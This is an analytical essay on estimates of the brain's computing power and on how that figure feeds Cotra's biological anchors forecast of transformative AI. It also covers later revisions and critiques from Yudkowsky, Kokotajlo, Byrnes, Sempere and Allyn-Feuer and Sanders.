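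The remaining analogies treat the brain more like a computer with a speed rating. The simplest uses the brain's total operations per second, but that total depends on what counts as an operation. For example, the brain has far more ion channel openings and closings per second than spikes arriving at synapses. Counting only additions and multiplications doesn't solve this. A synapse may in effect add a number to a neuron's voltage, but other processes may not match any single arithmetic step and may take several FLOP to model. Including those FLOP leads back to the mechanistic method and the question of how much detail to copy.

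Carlsmith finds it more promising to imagine an ideal programmer who can make the brain do any task its hardware allows, and to ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do all those tasks. This works for a V100 GPU, since even an ideal programmer can't get more than 10^14 FLOP/s out of it. For a brain, it's unclear which changes count as programming and which as rebuilding. Teaching someone calculus seems like programming, but adjusting their synapses one by one might amount to building a different machine. The tasks might also be much harder than anything people actually do.

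Carlsmith's claim is only about how much arithmetic a computer would need to match the brain. None of these definitions implies that the brain itself does 10^15 FLOP/s.

### How well the synthesis holds up

The similar results from the four methods are weaker evidence than they would be if the methods were independent. The supercomputer estimate starts from the same count of arriving spikes as the mechanistic method, and the inputs to the visual cortex estimates are too uncertain for those estimates to confirm much.

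Carlsmith regards the energy argument as independent evidence because much of it would still apply if his assumptions about neurons were wrong. That seems fair, but the argument only gives an upper limit near 10^21, which is too high to help decide between 10^15 and 10^18. The case for a figure near 10^15 therefore depends mostly on the mechanistic method.

Carlsmith says the low and high ends of that method's range are "neither principled nor fully independent". The similar ranges for synapses, firing decisions and learning therefore don't confirm one another. But the midpoint is less sensitive than the ends. If he had set the top of the range at 10^16 or 10^18 instead of 10^17, the midpoint would have moved only to about 3 × 10^14 or 3 × 10^15.

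The central figure also doesn't depend much on how the methods are weighted. Averaging the exponents of six figures gives about 3 × 10^15. These are the midpoints of the main mechanistic range, the two retina estimates, the visual cortex range and the supercomputer estimate, plus the V100 comparison at 10^14. Without the deep networks for the retina, the result falls to about 8 × 10^14, and without Moravec's retina figures it rises to about 6 × 10^15. Carlsmith did no such averaging, and the stability is partly luck, because very high and very low estimates happen to cancel out. Still, getting a central figure far from 10^15 would require rejecting most of his evidence rather than reweighting it.

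A more serious worry is that the true number could be higher for many different reasons. Dendrites, learning, precise timing, glia and gap junctions might each have only a modest chance of adding a lot of computation, but the chance that at least one of them does could be large. Carlsmith replies that these possibilities are correlated. If synapses do complicated things that no simple model can capture, dendrites probably do too, and if synapses don't, several of the worries disappear together. Some of the uncertainties could also lower the number, since firing rates, for instance, could be lower than he assumes.

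That reply is sound, but if neuroscientists are wrong about one kind of complexity, they may be wrong about several at once. This correlation makes very high numbers less likely, but higher when they do occur. That is a good reason to keep a long upper tail, as the review does by leaving 25 per cent of the probability above 10^17.

His preference for lower numbers also needs some care because, as he acknowledges, it's easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than to show that it's required. A single efficient program would prove that 10^13 is enough, but proving that 10^18 is necessary would mean ruling out every program that uses less. This gives the lower numbers an advantage unrelated to how complicated the brain is, and the advantage shrinks for anyone who cares about the programs that engineers will actually write.

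### Later estimates

Most later estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second and lowers the top of that range to 10^14. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" on what artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything people can) would need.

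Byrnes doesn't require a program to copy each neuron. The cortex contains minicolumns, which are closely connected groups of about 100 neurons. If each minicolumn does a single job in the brain's learning algorithm, a programmer could write code for that job without simulating the neurons. The brain may also represent a piece of information by activating a few random cells from a huge pool, whereas a computer could just assign it a serial number. These are guesses about what future neuroscience will find, and Byrnes says that nobody really knows. They support the view that 10^14 could be enough, but they don't show that a neuron-by-neuron model would run with that much computing power.

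One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* accepts 10^14 arriving spikes a second as the better median but thinks a graphics chip would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to handle them. These chips reach their top speed only when they multiply full grids of numbers. Most neurons in a patch of cortex aren't connected to one another, so a grid with a place for every possible connection would be mostly zeros. The commenter estimates that it would have at least 10^15 entries instead of 10^14, and updating every entry 100 times a second would take 10^17 operations a second. Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, multiplies 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second and gets 6.8 × 10^16.

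These figures are closer to Byrnes's than they look. Most of the difference comes from updating every connection at fixed intervals instead of only when a spike arrives, and in the first case also from storing the zeros. Carlsmith's estimates assume a machine that wastes no operations this way. So the objections are a good reason not to equate 10^14 useful operations with a chip rated at 10^14 FLOP/s, but they aren't evidence that the brain's tasks require more arithmetic.

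Another person spent a few months on the question, using different sources and reasoning, and also arrived at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. If asked to be more precise, this person would put the figure slightly higher, but below 5 × 10^15. The estimate covers what the brain does over seconds. Chemical cascades and changes in gene activity also matter over longer periods, but they are too slow to add much to the total per second.

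This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the estimates aren't fully independent, because anyone who tries to answer the question has to draw on much the same neuroscience, and Byrnes openly starts from Carlsmith's numbers. With 10^14 spikes arriving each second, 10^14 FLOP/s allows one FLOP per spike and 10^15 allows ten. Carlsmith's best guess is that short-term changes in synaptic strength alone take at least a few FLOPs per spike, so 10^14 looks a little low for a model that keeps every synapse.

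## How the biological anchors model used the figure

Cotra thought forecasts like Kurzweil's predicted dates that were too early because they underestimated the resources needed to find the right software. Her biological anchors model therefore uses the brain figure to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, then estimates when a company or government could afford it.

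*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) focuses on a single trained model that would transform the world if people ran many copies of it. In an interview about the draft, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra explained that transformative AI (TAI) is AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

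Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether such AI had a decent chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had put the chance at at least 10 per cent by 2036. Cotra told Filan that if nobody could plausibly describe how it might arrive in the next 30 years, working with high-school students would make more sense, because the people who will build the technology might not be researchers yet.

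### From the brain to a model

Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith's work as her central estimate of the brain's computing power, and treats it as uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude.

Cotra assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as a brain, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She guesses that not having to do everything a person does could reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. But she also assumes that the AI designs of 2020 were about a hundred times less efficient than the brain's, because engineers usually do worse than evolution. Cameras are bulkier than eyes, cost more to make and have fewer megapixels. Solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but are far more expensive to manufacture.

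The research group Epoch AI defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. A person reads three or four words a second. A model that reads a thousand times faster, on a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s, uses as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain. Using this unit, Cotra can ignore how fast a model runs during training, which engineers can choose.

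The tenfold adjustment is a judgement, and comparisons with animals are only a loose check on it. On Cotra's assumptions, the AI models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She sees no obvious conflict between this and what those models could do. Because nobody knows how to rank a language model against a bee, the comparison might reveal an error of ten orders of magnitude but is too rough to confirm a factor of ten.

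### From running a model to training it

The computation needed for training is the product of three numbers:

Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The brain figure sets the first number in this formula and also affects the third, because a bigger model needs more data.

To get from FLOP to data, Cotra first estimates how many parameters the model has. Parameters are the values that training adjusts, such as the strengths of a network's connections. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. Cotra expects a transformative model to run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second. The top of that range would match a fighter pilot's reactions, and most of it fits how often a synapse receives a spike. A model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters.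 She centres her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

Cotra then assumes, largely from experiments with language models, that the data needed grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as much data. A reader discussing her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the model's median requirement as 22 trillion data points.

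The remaining number depends on what counts as a data point. A language model gets feedback after each word it predicts. A program that plays StarCraft, a strategy game, may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback in the form of a win or a loss. Under natural selection, one data point is an animal's whole life, and the feedback is whether it reproduced. Cotra uses the term "effective horizon length" for roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

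She considers very long horizons because a transformative model may need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Current training methods are much less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players train for a few years. Animals evolved their ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, so training a model to learn equally well might require feedback on the same timescale.

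People can shorten the horizon by rewarding a model for steps that they expect to be useful later. Engineers might also be able to build a long piece of reasoning out of short steps and train each one separately, or skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones.

In one calculation, Cotra assumed that a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that take about a second, the same share of what remains goes to skills that take about ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent. The longer horizon requires about 150,000 times as much computation.

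She calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, but she told Filan that the brain figure is the most important input because it is part of every anchor. To account for the uncertainty about horizon length, she uses three ranges. The short range runs from one second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium and long ranges have medians of nearly nine hours and about a year.

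The short-horizon case works out as follows:

10^16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 2.2 × 10^13 data points = 7 × 10^30 FLOP

This is close to Cotra's median of 10^31. Her medians for the medium and long ranges are 3 × 10^34 and 10^38, about 4 and 14 times higher than the same calculation gives. Epoch AI lists different medians for the short and long ranges, 10^32 and 10^37. All these numbers are accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

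### The six anchors

Cotra derives three "neural network" anchors from the three ranges of horizon length and adds three more that use biology differently. Each weight in the table is her probability that the anchor describes the least computation needed with the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What it starts from | Median training FLOP | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
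| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 10 times more |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | About 60 times more |
| Genome | A brain-sized model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 10 times more |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | About 60 times more |
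| Long horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% | About 60 times more |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | Depends on why the figure is higher |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% | None |

The factor of 60 arises because the brain figure enters the calculation twice. Raising it tenfold means ten times as many FLOP per second and 6.3 times as much data, which multiply to 63. Cotra rounds this up to about two orders of magnitude.

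The lifetime anchor uses the brain figure most directly:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The initial estimate of 10^24 operations is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, and would have cost $10 million at Cotra's estimate of 2020 prices. She thinks this estimate is far too low, because AI systems already need much more experience than people get. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, read about as much text as a person could in 100 lifetimes, but was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. She therefore raises the estimate a thousandfold, to 10^27.

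She then adjusts all the anchors to account for the fact that nobody had yet trained a transformative model. If the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar had been enough, some company would presumably have trained one. So she rules out anything below that level and partly discounts everything from there up to 10^27 FLOP. This removes about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and moves its median to 10^28 FLOP, but hardly affects the higher anchors.

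The genome anchor is based on the assumption that training only has to find as much information as evolution stored in DNA, about 750 million bytes. The brain figure still sets how much computation the model uses each second, but it no longer affects the amount of training data. Cotra is sceptical, partly because the anchor implies costs for smaller models that seem too low. She estimates that training an ordinary network smaller than a mouse's brain to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do would have cost about $200 million in 2020. Under the genome anchor, it would have cost less than $3 million. Researchers had already tried to build systems that learn this way, and she thinks they would have had more success if it had been that cheap.

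The evolution anchor comes from a much larger sum:

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The first number is roughly the time since animals first had neurons. The second is the combined computation of all the animals alive at any moment, most of it from tiny ones. Cotra assumes 10^21 animals, each with about as much computing power as a nematode worm. She puts a nematode at 10^4 FLOP/s, which makes the total 10^25 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, today's seven billion people would add almost as much, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but there were no people for nearly all of the time since neurons first appeared.

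A mistake about human brains alone would therefore change the evolution anchor little, but one about synapses in general would matter, because the worm's 10^4 FLOP/s comes from its roughly 7,500 synapses at about one FLOP per second each. If an average synapse needs a thousand times as much, the anchor rises to 10^44 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) instead estimates the total from thermodynamics.

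Cotra assigns a 90 per cent probability that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. One of her reasons is that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution used in one second, and by that standard AlphaStar should be no more capable than a primitive jellyfish.

She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. Weighting the anchors equally gave a similar chance of transformative AI within 30 years, but quite different chances within five or ten. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

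### From FLOP to a year

Three trends determine when someone can afford the training run. Epoch AI summarises Cotra's assumptions about them:

- The price of computation halves every two and a half years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

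She starts from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and expects the largest run to cost about $1 billion in 2025.

In a rough calculation with the medium-horizon anchor, the training run needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At 2020 prices that would cost $3 × 10^17, thousands of times the world's annual output. By 2044, cheaper hardware cuts the cost by a factor of nearly 800. Better algorithms cut it by the same factor again if they halve the computation required every two and a half years, which brings it to about $500 billion. If the American economy grows by 3 per cent a year, 1 per cent of its GDP will be a little over $400 billion by then, so the run becomes affordable at about that time.

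Cotra's own calculation uses full probability distributions, and her estimates of the training computation span about 22 orders of magnitude. It also includes the anchors that require more computation and the 10 per cent chance that no anchor is enough, in which case she assumes that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. Epoch AI reports the result as about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounds to 2050.

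These are only the probabilities that somebody could afford the computation. Cotra thought the model was too optimistic about the near future, when shortages of data or other obstacles could delay a project, and too pessimistic about later decades, when researchers might have found cheaper methods. She considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest.

### What a different brain figure would do

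The table repeats the medium-horizon calculation with values other than 10^15 to show roughly how much the date depends on that figure. The dates follow from Cotra's central growth rates but are not her results.

| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Training FLOP, medium horizon | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^29 | 2030 |
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^32 | 2039 |
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^34 | 2044 |
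| 10^16 | 2 × 10^36 | 2051 |
| 10^18 | 8 × 10^39 | 2066 or later |

A tenfold error moves the date by five to seven years. A thousandfold error makes it 14 years earlier if the true figure is lower, and at least 22 years later if it is higher. The delay is larger because spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s, after which affordable computation grows more slowly. The 2066 date assumes that hardware and algorithms keep improving at the same rate for over 40 years, which Cotra doesn't expect, so the real delay would be longer.

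The full forecast would move somewhat differently, since the lifetime and genome anchors depend less on the brain figure. A much lower figure would also trigger Cotra's adjustment for the amount of computation companies could already afford. If the brain needed only 10^12 FLOP/s, the short-horizon anchor would fall to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. She partly discounts that level because nobody had produced a transformative model using close to that much computation.

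A thousandfold error shifts the forecast by only a couple of decades because of exponential growth. While all three trends continue, affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, rises tenfold about every two and a half years. Carlsmith's uncertainty therefore matters much less for the forecast than it would for someone who wanted to build a machine that just matches the brain.

Horizon length affects the training requirement even more than the brain figure does. Changing the brain figure by a factor of a thousand changes the requirement by a little over five orders of magnitude, while going from the short-horizon anchor to the long one changes it by seven. Better neuroscience could narrow the uncertainty about the brain figure but would do little to narrow the uncertainty about horizon length, which depends on how engineers manage to train their models.

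### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 (up from 15 per cent two years earlier) and 60 per cent by 2050.

Her main reason was that automating most AI research might be enough to make AI transformative, even if it could not do most of a remote worker's job. If human researchers were ten years from building an AI that can do science, AI systems that sped up their research tenfold would cut that to one year. Automating a single field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. It should also take a shorter horizon, because programmers have produced huge amounts of code for a model to learn from.

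This also weakened her case for long horizons. She still thought training a model to learn as efficiently as a person would be expensive, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn that efficiently. She now gave significant weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Language models have a horizon of about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her original short-horizon anchor.

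She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting that alone makes the date about two and a half years earlier on the trends in her model. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters had predicted. She expected demand for AI to draw more money into research than she had assumed in her trend lines, and AI to speed up some of the work.

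In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the amount of training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, not to that number raised to the power 0.8, as Cotra had assumed. Their work made it possible to train better language models with the same computation, but it pushed Cotra's forecast later. Her method uses the brain to set the size of the model, and a model of a given size now needed more data. Under the new rule, a tenfold higher brain figure raises the training requirement a hundredfold instead of 63-fold.

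One reader of the update drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that evolution may have given people bigger brains to make up for a shortage of data, since they can't live twice as long to gather twice as much experience. An AI system with plenty of data might then match a person's abilities using a much smaller model. Another reader replied that a bigger model learns faster from the same new information, and that this is a large part of what makes people intelligent. If the first reader is right, Carlsmith's figure could be correct for the brain but too high for a transformative model.

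Cotra's ten-year revision came from what she thought a model would have to do, how she expected people to train it and how much computation they could buy, and not from any new evidence about the brain.

### Karnofsky and Davidson

Karnofsky summarises the model for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, and calls it "the forecast I find most informative", with some caveats. He applies it to AI that can automate essentially everything people do to advance science and technology.

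In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have pointed out to him, but still finds the method useful for setting limits rather than a precise date. Epoch AI gives one reason why the method might be useful for this. Training a single enormous model is a brute-force way to produce transformative AI, so the date when someone could afford it is a soft upper limit on when such AI arrives. For that purpose, avoiding a brain figure that is too low matters more than getting it exactly right. Carlsmith's figure suits this use because he put it forward as probably enough computing power, not as the minimum.

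Cotra's draft simply extends past trends in hardware and algorithms into the future, regardless of what AI can do by then. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, developed this part further in the *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson 2023), which models AI helping to improve AI. In his model, progress depends on how much work goes into research, and AI systems do a growing share of that work well before they can do all of it. Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas, and staff at Epoch AI wrote the program that runs the model.

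According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback brings the median date forward by ten years, to 2043. It should also make the date less sensitive to the brain figure. In Cotra's version, a tenfold higher figure delays the date by five to seven years, because better hardware, better algorithms and higher spending take that long to make up the difference. If AI speeds up research enough to double the growth rate of affordable computation, the same increase delays the date by about half as many years.

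## Forecasters' objections and how the forecast has fared

Most of the forecasters who criticised the biological anchors model objected to how Cotra used Carlsmith's figure, not to the figure itself. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders are the exception. Their estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's.

### Yudkowsky's case against using the brain at all

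Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as imaginary arguments with forecasters. In the 1980s, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and expected human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed without human-level AI arriving. Around 2006, as Yudkowsky remembers it, someone on the internet added up the computation in every brain that had lived before modern humans, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Each new forecaster thought the last one had just picked the wrong biological quantity. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra repeated the mistake when she switched from the computation needed to run a brain to the computation needed to train one.

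In his view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain shows only how much computation evolution's design uses, and engineers won't use evolution's methods.

He compares this to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy too differently for the brain's wattage to help predict when AI will arrive, and he expects the same to be true of computation.

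Karnofsky answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if the history of AI supported it, for example, if AI had improved as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at around an insect's level of power. He thinks computation has this kind of record, and that engineers are more likely to match the brain's efficiency in using computation than in using energy.

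This answers the analogy, but it makes the argument depend on the history of AI rather than on biology. That history shows that AI improves with more computation, but not that anything special happens when a model reaches the brain's level.

One reader of Karnofsky's reply said that evolution and human researchers search for intelligent designs in such different ways that forecasters need to show a connection before using one to predict the other. Another reader replied that one exists, because researchers know about brains, and deep learning came partly from imitating them.

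None of this suggests that Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is too low. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps a second in sequence, so it can imitate a slow parallel machine, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one. He also doubts that the brain's software is even 1 per cent as efficient as it could be. If he's right, 10^15 FLOP/s is more than enough.

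### Karnofsky's loose upper limit

Karnofsky's main defence is that Cotra never assumed the first transformative AI would be a brain-sized network trained by brute force. He argues that the date when somebody can afford to train one that way is only a soft upper limit, so if better methods turn up first, as Yudkowsky expects, transformative AI would arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky points out that this works only if brute force would succeed, which he doubted. He mostly expected a GPT model scaled up to brain size to stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, which didn't exist yet. Karnofsky thought a system not too different from GPT was a strong contender.

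So far Karnofsky has been closer to the truth. In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and found that AI had mostly kept improving with scale as predicted. But since about 2024 companies have also improved their models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, so this isn't quite the test Yudkowsky described.

Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents object that he can't call Cotra's date predictably too late without accepting it as an upper limit of sorts. He accepts that there is "some justice" in this and separates his two claims. The first is that the method provides almost no information about when AI will arrive. The second, which he bases on his own view of AI, is that Cotra's dates are too late.

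He also brings up Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median of about 2050, published in 2020, fits the rule. Karnofsky replies that his median was 40 years away, and that several people who had read the same report had medians of 15 years or less. One reader fitted a line to a set of past forecasts, and the line gave a date more than 30 years away for a forecast made when Cotra's was. But when this reader left out every forecast of a date after 2100, the median of the rest was 25 years away.

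Karnofsky doesn't mind the comparison with Moravec. If transformative AI arrives around the middle of this century, then it has been sensible for the past few decades to forecast it "a few decades" away, and Moravec's 1988 guess was better than the common view that AI was nowhere close. Platt's law is a reason to be suspicious of Cotra's date, but it can't show which of her inputs is wrong.

### Kokotajlo's case for lower requirements

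Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, objected to how Cotra spread her uncertainty. In a 2021 essay, he imagined that researchers in 2020 had a trillion times as much computing power, enough for training runs of about 10^35 FLOP. They could train far larger language models, train agents on huge collections of games, or run something like evolution. He thought at least one of these projects would very probably produce transformative AI.

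Cotra was much less sure that 10^35 FLOP is enough. The anchors with medians below that amount have a combined weight of 65 per cent, but each covers a wide range, so her probability is closer to half.

Someone who is more confident than Cotra that 10^35 FLOP is enough also has to estimate how far below 10^35 the requirement falls. A forecaster who is 80 per cent sure that 10^35 is enough, and who spreads that probability evenly over the 12 orders of magnitude above 10^23 (roughly the compute used to train GPT-3), gives a 40 per cent chance that the requirement is below 10^29 FLOP. Cotra's weights imply perhaps 10 per cent, because only the lifetime anchor has a median that low. Companies will reach 10^29 long before 10^35, so this forecaster should expect AI much sooner than she does.

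However, an even spread makes an assumption of its own, that a requirement of 10^25 is just as likely as one of 10^34. Cotra had reasons to doubt the low numbers, such as how much more data AI systems need than people do. The argument also depends on being very confident that 10^35 would be enough, and imagining promising projects is weak evidence that they would work. Still, Cotra moved towards Kokotajlo's position in her 2022 revision.

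Kokotajlo objects to the weights on the anchors, and his objection doesn't affect the brain figure. If he's right, the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra used as a central case, is closer to an upper limit.

### Byrnes and the lifetime anchor

Steven Byrnes thinks Cotra gave too little weight to the possibility that engineers will build something that learns like a brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem learns from experience during an animal's life, a bit like an artificial neural network that starts out random. The steering subsystem, which evolution built, guides what the learning subsystem learns.

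If engineers could write an algorithm like the learning subsystem, training it should take about as much experience as a person gets while growing up. The lifetime anchor, 10^24 FLOP before Cotra's adjustments, would then be the relevant one. With Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain, the anchor comes to only 10^23 FLOP, about what training GPT-3 took. Cotra's thousandfold increase, which allows for the extra experience that existing AI systems need, wouldn't apply to such an algorithm.

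On this view, the brain figure is the main input to the training cost but has little effect on the date, which depends mostly on when somebody discovers the algorithm. Nobody has a trend line for that discovery. Even if the brain needed 10^18 FLOP/s, a lifetime of computation would take 10^27 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 billion at Cotra's estimate of 2020 prices.

Yudkowsky makes a similar suggestion to people who insist on using biology. He imagines a scale that runs from the computation that evolution used to produce brains down to the computation that one brain uses. As researchers learn more, the amount they need falls towards the lower end, and he thinks the discovery of gradient descent has already lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude.

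Evolution also spent a very long time on the steering subsystem and the learning algorithm's settings, which is a problem for Byrnes's argument. Engineers would have to work these out or search for them, and each serious attempt might take a whole simulated childhood. A thousand attempts would bring the total back to 10^27 FLOP, which matches Cotra's estimate after her thousandfold increase.

The progress since 2020 has come from language models, not from copying the brain's learning algorithm. According to a summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes doesn't count these models as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and thinks benchmarks fail to show large gaps in their ability to plan and act alone over long periods. Those gaps have narrowed, and by late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This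 doesn't refute Byrnes, because his argument is about a kind of system that nobody has built yet.

### Sempere and the missing environment

The evolution anchor is supposed to be a rough upper limit, because repeating evolution should work even if every other approach fails. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected in 2022 that it leaves out a potentially enormous amount of computation. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate at least some of the animals' environment, such as food, predators and weather.

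Cotra's total treats every animal as a nematode worm with 10^4 FLOP/s. If simulating each worm's surroundings takes another 10^4 FLOP/s, the total doubles. If it takes 10^6, which isn't much for a patch of soil and everything living in it, the total rises about a hundredfold to 10^43 FLOP. A more detailed simulation could take far more. One reader of Karnofsky's reply argued that nobody knows how much computation repeating evolution would take, because nobody knows how much detail matters.

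An engineer wouldn't have to copy nature so closely. Researchers already train game-playing programs in simple artificial worlds, and they could select for intelligence directly rather than only when it helps an animal survive. Karnofsky sees good reason to believe that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

Sempere is right that 10^41 isn't a proven upper limit, but the correction doesn't involve the human brain figure and would change the forecast very little. The anchor has a weight of 10 per cent and, according to a reply in the discussion of *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, implies roughly a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century. Even if Sempere's objection reduced that chance to zero, Cotra's probability for 2100 would fall by only about five points, from 78 to 73 per cent.

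### A brain figure of 10^20 or more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach a very different forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which they entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They use a demanding definition, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labor.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each given the earlier ones. It gives a 60 per cent chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms, but only 16 per cent that the cost of running an AI that matches a person falls below $25 an hour. The other steps include making cheap robots, producing enough chips and electricity, and avoiding derailment by war or regulation. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4 per cent.

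The 16 per cent depends heavily on their brain figure of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which leads them to conclude that costs must fall by about five orders of magnitude. With Carlsmith's figure, an hour of human-level work would take 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. That would have cost $36 at Cotra's original estimate of 2020 prices, and about $4 after she corrected it. The cost requirement they think unlikely to be met by 2043 would therefore already have been met, if someone had the right software.

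Electricity costs differ in the same way. Running enough V100 chips to perform 10^20 FLOP/s would take 300 megawatts, which costs $30,000 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips would draw 3 kilowatts and cost 30 cents an hour. Newer chips are more efficient, but by far less than the factor of 1,000 that a brain figure of 10^20 FLOP/s would require.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrongly say that Carlsmith ignores the computation neurons need to decide when to fire. He allots 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to firing decisions. Their own figure is possible, since it is close to Kording's high-end estimate and to the one implied by the first deep network to imitate a neuron, but they treat the high end of the evidence as if it were the middle. Carlsmith's probabilities imply only about a 10 per cent chance that a neuron-by-neuron model needs more than 10^20 FLOP/s, and a better network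 has since cut the deep-network estimate more than a thousandfold.

Correcting the brain figure would still leave AGI by 2043 unlikely on their method. If the running cost were certain to fall far enough, their estimate would rise from 0.4 per cent to 2.5 per cent. A smaller brain figure would also reduce the number of chips and power stations needed, and they give a 46 per cent chance that enough will be built. Making that step certain too raises the result to only about 5 per cent, because most of their pessimism comes from the number of steps.

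A commenter on the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, questioned whether the multiplication counts some of the same risks twice. The 60 per cent estimate for algorithms already seems to reflect the many ways complicated projects fail, yet later steps include the risk that the project fails because the algorithms run too slowly.

One of the two replied in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that each probability does assume success at the earlier steps. But if training an early AGI takes 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 operations, that AGI can't help build the chips and power stations needed to train it. Less advanced AI can help, and they say they accounted for that, but they don't expect it to speed up construction dramatically.

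That answers the objection in principle, but it is very hard to do in practice. If the algorithms arrive early, AI is probably also attracting a lot of money and speeding up research, which makes several later steps more likely together. Ten separate estimates can easily understate this correlation.

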